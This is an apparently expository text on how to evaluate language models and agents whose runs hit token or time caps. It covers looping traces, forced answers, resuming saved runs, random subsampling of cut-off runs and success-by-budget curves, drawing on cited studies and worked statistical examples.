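A loop can reveal little about the work that came before it. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3 1.5B had to find a probability after splitting the letters A to L into six pairs. Running at temperature zero, it counted the possible pairings correctly, then began repeating how a pair becomes a word and never stopped. Its teacher model continued from the text just before the final loop, also at temperature zero, and made substantial progress without looping, so the student's work had not reached a dead end. More tokens at the same temperature would almost certainly not have helped the student, but a higher temperature might have let it escape the loop.

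A model can loop without repeating its exact wording. In 140 of the 697 failed counting traces, the largest category, the model kept rederiving the count in nearly identical passes until the budget ran out. In some of these traces, it reached the correct count and then abandoned it. A simple search for repeated text could miss such a loop if the wording changed a little each time.

Dai and Fan also compared token use on sequences too long for a model to count reliably:

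- About 2,100 tokens in the median trace with a correct answer
- About 2,700 in the median trace with a wrong number
- About 6,400 in the median trace that returned no number

Nearly all the traces in the last group ended at the token cap, so they were long partly by definition. Longer sequences can also take more tokens and be harder to count. Still, a higher cap often didn't help. Dai and Fan retested the sixteen model configurations that had exhausted the original cap of 8,192 tokens, this time allowing 32,768. Eight still ran out, on sequences of only 40 to 100 items.

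### Early errors

Of the three prime-factor runs, the one that answered 353 would have looked the most promising just before it finished. A reader judging it by its method and organisation would have expected it to succeed, but the model had already rejected the correct answer because of an early slip.

Some mistakes are harmless. In the run that was cut off at 43, the model miscalculated a remainder, but nothing later depended on it. To tell whether a mistake matters, the reader has to find it and then trace which results use it.

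An early error can also cause a loop. Pipis and colleagues describe a run on a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the last digit must be even and that the number must be divisible by 11. It then misapplied the second condition, reached a contradiction and started again, repeating the same mistake several times. The two sets of alternating digits must each add up to 18, because all the digits total 36 and no other split gives sums that differ by a multiple of 11. A reader who knows this can find the error quickly, but other readers may mistake the repetition for careful checking.

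### Milestones and partial credit

Evaluators can list the intermediate results a solution needs and give credit for each, instead of judging the whole transcript. A cut-off run that produced three of five results then scores 60% instead of zero. This score measures how far the agent got along the evaluators' chosen route, which helps show where agents get stuck. It is a poor predictor of whether they will finish, because the last steps may need a different skill.

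Suppose a task has five steps that must be done in order, and a failure at any step ends the run. One agent passes each of the first four steps 90% of the time and the last one 2% of the time. A second agent passes each step 60% of the time. The first agent completes 3.1 steps on average and the second 1.4, so the first scores much higher with partial credit. But the first finishes the task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 7.8% for the second.

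In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed using milestones to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. An evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁).

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using ten tasks with GPT-4o and, for easier ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared the estimates with the success rates in 100 complete runs per task. The measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for one task when a run counted as successful only if the agent had submitted every milestone correctly and in order. It fell outside for seven when only the final answer mattered, and the estimates were consistently too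 low because the agents were succeeding by routes that the milestones did not include. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose sequential tasks, so they expect the bias to be worse in work such as debugging, where people can often fix several things in any order.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asks what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every test at every milestone. In its example, the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If the agent's true success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, the probability of 40 failures in a row would be 0.912⁴⁰, or about 2.5%, so the evaluator can't rule out that rate with more than 97.5% confidence.

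What the record implies about a longer campaign depends on how much progress the agent loses with each failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that on one pass is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. The record then supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough, and the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts.

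Both figures assume that the agent continues no better from a milestone it reached by itself than from one the evaluator prepared, and the tests don't check this. An agent that reached the milestone by itself may have useful notes from the earlier steps. It may also have made an undetected error, so an evaluator can't assume that a cut-off run would have continued as well as a run from a clean, prepared state.

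A second language model, called a model judge, can read the transcript and mark which milestones the agent reached. In *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, the judge gives credit for a milestone if the agent obtained the expected value to within 1% in the correct context, by any method. If the final answer is wrong, the judge labels the earliest missed milestone the "break point", where the reasoning went wrong. That rule would not work for a cut-off run, because the first missing milestone may be the step the agent was about to take.

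### Predicting how a run would end

Run length is the simplest predictor of accuracy. In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) tested o1-mini and o3-mini on 4,428 olympiad-level problems. After adjusting for subject and difficulty, they found that each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a fall in accuracy of 3.16 points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. At medium effort, about half of o3-mini's responses longer than 12,000 tokens were wrong. At high effort, the error rate reached that level only at about 30,000 tokens. A length that suggests an error at one effort setting can therefore be normal at another, even for the same model. Some of the fall in accuracy may still come from harder problems taking longer, because difficulty can vary considerably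 within each difficulty group.

Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, may hold information that the transcript lacks. Dai and Fan trained a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of activations, to estimate the running count in six open models. For sequences the models could count, the probe's rounded estimate from the early layers was correct 69% to 96% of the time. On longer sequences, the early-layer estimate was no longer exact but still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer estimate fell. A model can therefore hold some information that never reaches its answer. But this probe only estimates the state of the task. To predict whether a run will succeed, an evaluator would need a different probe, trained on runs with known endings.

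An evaluator can also ask the agent whether it can still succeed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run, stopping after every turn except the last to ask the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or say that success was impossible. The questions could not affect the original runs, which had already been recorded.

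The forecasts were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In failed runs, more than 70% of forecasts still rated success as possible after 60% of the budget was gone, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues also calculated what would happen if evaluators stopped each run at its first "impossible" forecast.

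| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms per forecast in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The low false-alarm rates are per forecast, and a long run has many forecasts, any of which could end it. Overall, the rule would lower success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points. An "impossible" forecast is useful evidence that a run will fail, but a forecast of success is weak evidence that it will succeed, because the models also predicted success in most failed runs. The forecasts also concern success within the budget, not with an ample one.

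Training can improve these forecasts. A small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed on the puzzles rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But when Lin and colleagues tested trained forecasters on another type of task, the forecasters kept only 17–36% of their score on a combined measure of forecast quality.

### Checking the labels

A label such as "loop" or "making progress" is a prediction about how the run would have continued. Two readers who agree on a label may both be wrong, so agreement is not enough to validate it. The best check is to label the cut-off runs first, then continue a random sample of them and compare the labels with what happened. The same model should continue each run at the same settings, since a stronger model can escape a loop that would have trapped the original one.

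Continuing a sample of the cut-off runs can make even a mediocre judge useful. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 cut-off runs and labels 400 promising and 600 hopeless. The evaluator continues 50 from each group, and 30 of the promising runs and 5 of the hopeless ones succeed. The estimated success rate for all 1,000 is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%. Treating the labels as outcomes would have given 40%. Equal success rates in the two groups would have shown that the labels carried no information about the outcome.

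The judge also needs the right material. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to tag transcripts for signs of refusal or giving up, but gave it one message at a time, without tool calls or hidden reasoning. Such a tagger can spot an apology, but it can't detect that the agent has issued the same command 40 times. The institute accepted the tags as accurate for its charts and listed validating them among the improvements it would like to make.

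Knowing the answer can also bias a judge. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* used GPT-5 mini to check 200 completed reasoning traces step by step, showing it only the problem and the steps so far. This made the judge less likely to excuse a bad step just because the final answer was right. For early errors, evaluators can also plant a mistake at a known step and see whether the judge finds it, as Wolf and colleagues did with one model.

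How accurate the labels must be depends on their purpose. Kirgis and colleagues note that a search for rare, dangerous actions may need only a few confirmed cases. People can easily discard false alarms, so the search should miss as few of these actions as possible. An evaluator estimating how many cut-off runs would have succeeded must limit both false alarms and misses, because calling a promising run hopeless biases the estimate as much as the reverse.

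## Forcing an answer or letting the run continue

If an evaluator can't tell from the transcript how a cut-off run would have ended, they can experiment on the run. Four experiments are common, and each tests something different.

| Experiment | Question it answers | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer at the cut | Can the model already answer from the work it has done? | The model must answer without finishing or checking |
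| Resume from the saved state | How would this run have ended with more room? | Nothing, if the saved state is complete and the model gets no new message |
| Start afresh with a larger budget | How often does the model succeed at the larger budget? | The attempt is a new one and may take another route |
| Rerun and state the budget | How well does the model do when it can plan for the limit? | Possibly everything, from the first token |

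The results can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose a model usually needs 6,000 tokens for a problem and the cap is 4,000. It may answer incorrectly if forced to answer at 4,000 tokens, correctly if allowed to continue, and correctly within 4,000 if it is given the limit and skips its usual checks.

### How to force an answer

A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning, then a marker that closes the reasoning block, then its answer. To force an answer, the evaluator gives the model the question and its unfinished reasoning, followed by the closing marker and a prompt such as "Answer:", and the model continues from there. This only works if the evaluator can edit the model's turn. Many commercial services don't allow that, so Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) had to limit the main experiments in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* to open models.

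Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, used this direct method for two models. For five others, they sent the question and the unfinished reasoning in a new request with reasoning switched off. They told the model that the unfinished reasoning was its own and asked only for an option letter and a confidence score.

Closing the reasoning block doesn't always stop the reasoning. On hard mathematics and programming tasks, Wu and colleagues found that models interrupted early often went on reasoning in the answer itself, which could grow to ten times its usual length. Such an answer shows what the model can do with more reasoning than the budget allowed. Requiring the final format immediately made the mathematics answers shorter but less accurate. It had little effect in programming, because the models reasoned in code comments instead. A tight cap on answer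 length prevents this extra reasoning, and Wang and colleagues allowed only 4 tokens with the direct method and 48 with the new request. However, a cap that tight is unsuitable when the answer is a whole program.

### What to compare a forced answer with

A model forced to answer may guess correctly without relying on its earlier reasoning. With four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time. If a model knows the answer in a fraction k of runs and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so an accuracy of 40% means it knew the answer in only 20% of runs. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, guessing almost never works.

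The model may also be able to answer from the question alone, by recalling a fact or ruling out implausible options. Researchers can control for this by forcing an answer with an empty reasoning block. Wang and colleagues did so for seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks in science, medicine and general knowledge. They let the models finish, then cut the saved reasoning at various lengths and forced an answer at each cut. If a run had finished within the given length, they kept its original answer.

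| Reasoning allowed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| 500 tokens | 65.5% |
| 1,500 tokens | 71.7% |
| 4,000 tokens | 75.0% |
| Full run | 76.9% |

Reasoning added about 12 points to the question-only score, bringing it to 65.5% at 500 tokens. Some of that gain came from runs that had finished by then. Without the question-only score, the whole 65.5% would seem to come from the reasoning.

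The control also has to use the same questions. Among the runs that Wang and colleagues actually cut at 1,500 tokens, forced answers were right 56.4% of the time. The question-only score of 53.4% covers all the questions, but long runs tend to be on harder ones, where that score was probably well below 53.4%. The three-point difference therefore probably understates how much 1,500 tokens of reasoning added.

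Wang and colleagues also gave the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a "decision model" that scores a fixed list of options without writing any text. Given the same last 1,000 tokens or so, Jev was right on 65.0% of the cut runs and the original models on 57.0%. Some of Jev's lead comes from its own knowledge, because it also did much better than the original models without any reasoning, at 68.0% across all questions. The lead therefore doesn't by itself show that the reasoning already contained answers the original models could not extract. To learn what a particular model could have done, the evaluator has to force the answer from that model.

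A third control is to check whether the reasoning already contains the right answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, included this check in a study of school and competition mathematics in 11 languages. They cut each reasoning trace after every 10% of its sentences, or every 5% for the competition problems, and forced an answer at each point. One model, Nemotron-32B, often wrote the correct answer in about the first 20% of its reasoning and then kept deliberating. If a cap stops such a run, forcing an answer only retrieves one the model had already found. The run failed because the model didn't stop, which is a different weakness from being unable to solve the problem.

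The other models in the study often gave the right answer to a school problem before they had written it anywhere, but rarely did so on the competition problems. With no reasoning at all, they solved around 20% of the school problems in languages such as English and Chinese. Liu and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of reasoning shown and measure the area under the curve, which would be 1 for a model that was right at every cut. For the largest of their three main models, working in English, the area was 0.75 on the school problems and 0.18 on the competition problems. An early forced answer to a hard problem is therefore likely to be wrong, even if the model was on its way to solving it.

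Some of the question-only successes may come from memory, because the school problems have been public for years. Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved without reasoning and changed one number in each. The largest model gave the old answer at least once in ten tries on 32% of the edited English problems. That figure somewhat overstates memorization, since about 10% of the edited problems kept the same answer. Even so, it makes sense to add problems with changed numbers to the question-only control.

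These studies are limited because Liu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues in their main tests, cut traces at fixed fractions of a full length they already knew. An evaluator with a real cut-off run doesn't know whether it was 30% or 90% complete, or whether it would ever have ended.

### Can unfinished reasoning be worse than none?

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model can do worse when its reasoning is cut short than when it doesn't reason at all. They measured how many tokens four models normally used, then capped them at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. On AIME, Gemini 3 Flash solved 67% of the problems without reasoning, but 17% when it reasoned under the 10% cap. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% without reasoning and 17% under the 50% cap. Grok 4.1 was the exception and still solved 83% under the 10% cap.

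Su and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their suggestion that a broken-off chain of reasoning misleads a model by leaving it with unresolved variables and premises. The method caps the tokens and scores the final answer, but has no separate step that ends the reasoning and asks for an answer. If runs that hit the cap mid-reasoning counted as wrong, Gemini's 17% may be little more than the share of problems it could finish in a tenth of its usual tokens. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved nothing at the 10% cap, which also suggests that their runs were unfinished. A model that was merely misled would probably have got some of the easier problems right.

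Experiments that forced answers found a milder effect. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose the later they interrupted a model. Wang and colleagues found that partial reasoning helps on balance but sometimes misleads. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer questions on its own and then again after reading the end of the first 10% of another model's reasoning. Its answer changed from wrong to right in 10.2% of cases and from right to wrong in 7.4%. Su and colleagues may therefore well be right about some runs, but a 50-point drop is more likely to come mostly from missing answers. Counting missing and wrong answers separately would show how much each contributes to the drop.

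### What a wrong forced answer shows

A wrong forced answer shows that the model could not turn its work so far into a correct answer on the spot. It is weak evidence that the full run would also end in a wrong answer, as Wang and colleagues' results on GPQA-Diamond show. On these graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was 72.9% when answers were forced at 1,500 tokens and 88.3% when the same runs were allowed to finish. At least 15.4 in every 100 runs therefore went from wrong to right, more than half of the 27.1 that were wrong at 1,500 tokens. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, letting the runs finish raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.9%. A wrong forced answer there usually meant a wrong final answer, unless many answers went from wrong to right while a similar number went from right to wrong.

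A correct forced answer also has limits, because the model might have switched to a wrong one if the run had continued. In a few of the tests by Wu and colleagues, a model did slightly better when interrupted late than when allowed to finish. Forced answers still give a fair score for a product that will force them. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a model would succeed with an ample budget, a forced answer is most useful when it is correct, the model's answer from the question alone is wrong, and a guess is unlikely to be right.

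### What has to be saved to resume a run

Resuming a cut-off run directly tests how it would have ended. If the run is a single reply, the evaluator needs only the text, and gives the model the question and its unfinished reasoning, with the original settings, to continue. A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so a resumed reply has the same chance of ending well as an uninterrupted one.

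An agent also has files and running programs. Its context has to be the one the model was working from, including any summary that had replaced earlier turns. Several systems built to pause or rewind agents show what can be lost.

- *TenonAgent* (2026) shuts down and rebuilds an agent's sandbox between actions, keeping the conversation and designated folders. Background servers, network connections, open shell sessions and the memory of running programs are all lost, so if later steps depend on any of these, it leaves the sandbox running.
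- *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the context with a snapshot of the agent's workspace. When it restores a snapshot, it deletes files the agent has created since and brings back deleted ones, but only on the paths it tracks.
- *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps frozen copies of running processes along with the matching files. A restored process carries on from the instruction after the save.

A snapshot of the machine cannot restore the world outside it. *Agent libOS* (2026) leaves external providers in whatever state they are in when the snapshot is restored. Restoring does not undo any emails the agent sent, and by then a login may have expired or a website may have changed.

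The interruption can affect the result even if no work is lost. A time limit may stop the agent halfway through a command, and repeating the command could duplicate some of its effects, so it's safer to save the state after each completed action and resume from the last save. A message such as "you now have more time" gives the agent information it would not have had in an uninterrupted run. If the agent knew the old limit, it may have rushed or dropped part of the task as the limit approached, which a larger budget can't undo. An evaluator can check for these effects by pausing some runs at random well before the cap, resuming them, and comparing their success rate with that of uninterrupted runs.

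### Resuming a random subset

Resuming every cut-off run can take far more compute than the original test, but resuming a random subset is often enough. The idea comes from postal surveys. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprinted excerpt from their 1946 article, Hansen and Hurwitz (2004) combined cheap questionnaires, which many people ignore, with expensive interviews, which most people accept. They proposed posting more questionnaires than needed and interviewing a sample of the people who didn't reply, to represent all the non-respondents. A short run corresponds to the questionnaire and a resumed run to the interview.

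Suppose an evaluator has 200 runs, of which 60 were correct, 40 were wrong and 100 hit the cap. The worst-case bounds on success with an ample budget are 30% and 80%. The evaluator picks 25 of the 100 cut-off runs at random and resumes them with a larger budget. Five end correctly, 12 end wrongly, and eight are still unfinished.

Each resumed run represents four cut-off runs, so the five correct answers represent 20. The estimated success rate at the larger budget is therefore (60 + 20)/200, or 40%. If all eight unfinished runs would have ended correctly with more tokens, the 13 successes would represent 52, and the estimate would be (60 + 52)/200, or 56%. The estimated range for an ample budget is now 40% to 56%, which is 16 percentage points wide, down from 50.

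The estimate has two sources of random error. The 200 runs are themselves a sample of what the model might do, and the evaluator resumed only 25 of the 100 that were cut off. If the runs are independent, the variance is roughly

0.4 × 0.6/200 + (100/200)² × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1/25 − 1/100) = 0.0012 + 0.0012 = 0.0024.

The standard error is the square root, 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 50% for success at the larger budget. Resuming all 100 runs would remove the second term and reduce the standard error to 3.5 points. (Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, gives an equivalent formula, but the last term as printed is divided by n² where it should be n³.)

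Allowing for sampling error, with a 95% margin at each end, also widens the range for an ample budget to about 30–67% and the original bounds to about 24–86%.

Resuming the cut-off runs takes less compute than starting again because the 60 original successes still count. With 25 fresh runs on randomly chosen tasks at the larger budget, the standard error would be 9.8 points, twice as large as with resumed runs. About half of the fresh runs would finish early, though, and use less compute than a resumed one.

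Hansen and Hurwitz wanted to reach the required precision at the lowest cost, and an evaluator can use the same calculation to decide how many capped runs to resume. With the proportions in this example, the best share to resume is the square root of the ratio of an average original run's cost to the cost of resuming a run. If resuming a run costs 16 times as much as an original run, the evaluator should resume a quarter of the capped runs. If it costs four times as much, the evaluator should make fewer original runs and resume half of those that hit the cap.

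### Why the choice must be random

Resuming only the cut-off runs that look promising can bias the estimated success rate in either direction. Suppose 40 of the 100 cut-off runs look promising and 16 of those would succeed, while only 4 of the other 60 would. The evaluator resumes 25 promising runs, and 10 succeed. Treating them as typical of all 100 gives (60 + 40)/200, or 50%, but the true rate is 40%. Adding just the 10 new successes to the original 60 gives 35%, because this counts every cut-off run that was not resumed as a failure. The evaluator can still resume promising runs at a higher rate if they sample from both groups and weight the results, as in the earlier example of the transcript judge.

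The weighting can matter more than anything else. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) studied an HIV programme in Kenya in which 3,624 of 8,977 patients had missed visits or dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of them and found 621. First-year mortality was 1.7% according to the clinics' records. Adding the deaths the workers discovered raised the estimate to 2.8%, but weighting the patients they found to represent all the dropouts raised it to between 9% and 10%.

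A follow-up sometimes leaves the original estimate unchanged. Smith describes a postal survey of nurses in which only 27% of those in California replied. A second, much smaller survey of non-respondents had a 91% response rate across California and Pennsylvania. Men made up 6.0% of the original Californian respondents and 10.6% of those followed up, so the first survey had clearly missed some men. Yet the two groups reported exactly the same average burnout. Smith points out that nobody could have known this without the second sample. Likewise, nobody can know whether cut-off runs would change the estimate of a model's capability without forcing an answer or letting the runs continue.

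Choosing runs at random does not solve the problem of the eight that remain unfinished. Statistics Canada has the same problem when it telephones a random sample of its non-respondents and some still don't answer. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, simulated a survey in which busy people were harder to reach and also differed in their answers. Some bias remained even when everyone received the full follow-up. Dropping the eight AI runs and reporting that 5 of 17 succeeded would be wrong, because it assumes that the longest runs would do as well as the others. That assumption would raise the estimate from 40% to 45%.

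### Starting afresh

Fresh runs at the larger budget don't require saved state. If the model has no information about the limit and the evaluator reruns every task, the result directly estimates the success rate at that budget. It doesn't show how the original cut-off runs would have ended, because the model may find a shortcut or make a new mistake when it starts again.

Wang and colleagues used fresh runs in this way when collecting their data. They repeated 416 runs, nearly all of which had reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, and raised the limit to 64,000. They kept 408 of the reruns, and 341 of those (84%) gave a valid answer. Some of the new runs may have finished in under 32,000 tokens, so this result doesn't show that 84% of the original runs were within 32,000 tokens of an answer.

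Rerunning only the cut-off tasks inflates the score, just as replacing cut-off runs does at the original budget. If all the tasks in the 200-run example are equally hard and a fresh run at the larger budget succeeds 40% of the time, rerunning the 100 cut-off tasks adds about 40 successes to the original 60, for a score of about 50% instead of 40%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of original runs and selective reruns is not a sample of what the models would do under a uniform limit of 64,000.

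### Telling the model its budget

A model that is told its limit can choose a shorter method, skip a check or stop in time to write an answer. Stating the budget therefore tests the model's planning as well as its ability to solve the problem. The models in the forecasting study described earlier that overestimated how far their remaining budget would go might plan badly even if they were told the exact figure.

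The closest evidence in these studies comes from Wu and colleagues, who inserted an instruction to answer faster into models' unfinished reasoning. Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B generally wrote less afterwards, but the length of Magistral's output hardly changed. Accuracy held up on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on harder ones. Much of that loss came from what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model stops reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. When the instruction came 90% of the way through, some models used more tokens reacting to it than they would have needed to finish.

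A model that plans to be brief from the start may do better than one that has to hurry later. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna at several effort settings, which tell a model how much to reason without setting a hard limit. It scored 85.1% on GPQA-Diamond at low effort, with an average of 559 output tokens, and 88.1% at high effort, with an average of 2,006. Capping the high-effort runs at 600 tokens would have stopped many of them before they answered, and readers might have concluded that 600 tokens were far too few for the task.

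An evaluator can measure the effect of stating the cap by randomly assigning runs to two groups with the same cap and telling the model about it in only one. If that group succeeds more often, some of the other group's cut-off runs failed because the model wasn't told when it had to finish. If it succeeds less often, stating the cap hurt performance. Either way, the evaluator should report the two groups' scores separately.

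## Testing at several budgets

An evaluator who lets every run continue to a high cap learns the success rate at that cap and at every smaller budget. The software only has to record how many tokens each run had used when it first got the right answer. Suppose five runs at a task each have a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens. One ends in a wrong answer at 3 million, and one reaches the cap. With a budget of 1 million, only one run would have succeeded, a success rate of 20%. The rate rises to 40% at 2 million and 60% at 6 million, and stays there up to the cap.

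McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, write each run i as a step:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Here sᵢ is the run's best score (1 for a correct answer), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The average of the steps is the success-by-budget curve.

Agents might work differently if they knew they had a shorter limit, and *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, gives the same warning about its own curves.

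### Height and slope

*Benchmarks as Software* recommends looking at where a curve rises and how high it ends. A curve that rises further to the left indicates a more efficient agent, and the final height shows how much the agent solves at the largest budget. When the study compared two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a longer time limit closed most of the gap between them. The weaker scaffold was mainly slower, which a single score at the old limit could not have shown.

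The score at the cap is a lower bound on success with an ample budget, and if the curve is still rising there, the bound may be far too low. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2),

where y(B) is the success rate at budget B. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, turns the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model succeeds in 60% of runs by 5 million tokens and 62% by 10 million, g is 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase.

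McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when g is below 1, which means the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. They present this threshold as a descriptive convention. One or two runs can decide which side of it a curve falls on. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.7, and two give 1.3. With 12 tasks and five runs each, one such success gives 5.5. A curve near the threshold could easily land on the other side if the test were repeated.

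The logarithmic scale also obscures how many more tokens the later gains require. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If the model in the example followed that pattern, the next 2 points would require another 10 million tokens per run, and the 2 points after that another 20 million.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

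McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only two of the models were tested on all seven.

In the five main benchmarks, each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right (or, on a medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other, it learned only that the software had saved the answer. In both conditions, the model could submit up to 999 answers, and the scaffold summarized earlier work when the context passed 130,000 tokens. A second model ended the run if it judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent.

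McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the usual published budget with scores at their own cap to see what ordinary tests miss. Terminal-Bench normally limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so the team estimated how many tokens its own runs had used when they reached those limits. The last column below shows each average gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
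|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64K | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16K | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. The gain per tenfold increase in budget was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and by the study's threshold, all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, multiplying the budget by more than 600 made almost no difference. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and FrontierMath has too few tasks for a precise estimate.

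AISI gives a much larger figure for software. In its July 2026 post, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is compatible with the table, which starts at the top of the range of usual budgets (7.3 million and 16 million tokens), after most of the improvement has happened. The bottom of the range is about 0.9 million for TerminalBench and 0.5 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

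The bottom of the range is probably the better guide to an ordinary TerminalBench score. The figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Most tasks stop well before 7.3 million tokens, so the 1.3-point gain understates how much the usual limits lower the score.

### Why caps stop the longest tasks first

Because longer tasks need more tokens, as AISI found, a fixed cap stops attempts at the longest ones first. The evidence comes from 78 of AISI's cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the cheapest successful run by any agent on each task. The tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take as a power law,

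tokens ∝ (human time)ᵖ,

with p between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. There was a lot of variation around this trend, and AISI has tested it in only these two fields.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens and an hour's work takes millions. This implies a steeper rise than an exponent of 1, which would give only 60 times as many tokens for the hour's work. The rule is best treated as a rough guide to scale.

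*Think Fast* (2026) found a slightly steeper relationship when it compared models instead of tasks. It measured how hard a problem each model could solve without writing out its reasoning, and expressed that difficulty in both human time and reasoning tokens. When human time rose tenfold, tokens rose roughly fifteenfold, an exponent of about 1.2.

The link between length and tokens also helps explain why benchmark curves rise smoothly. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that an agent's successes on each task cluster within a narrow range of token counts on a logarithmic scale. The curve for each task is therefore S-shaped, with little success before that range and little improvement after it. If a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that need about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens, each tenfold increase in the budget gives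 the agent enough tokens for another third of the tasks. With enough tasks that need amounts in between, the average success rate follows nearly a straight line on the same scale.

The curve therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model. In this example, it would flatten soon after 10 million tokens because none of the benchmark's tasks need much more than that. An evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that the model can't use more than 10 million tokens productively, even though the benchmark didn't test this.

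### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI's 80% time horizon for a model is how long a task takes a human when the model would succeed at it in 80% of attempts. A low budget cap can shorten the horizon by stopping attempts at long tasks. AISI estimated horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at two budgets, and the results differed widely.

| | 2.5M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
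| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |

A budget 20 times as large made the best models' horizon about seven times as long. If the cap had been the only limit, the horizon should have become at least 20 times as long, given an exponent of 1 or less. Many long tasks therefore probably still fail at 50 million tokens for other reasons, although the horizon estimate also depends on the curve AISI fitted to the results.

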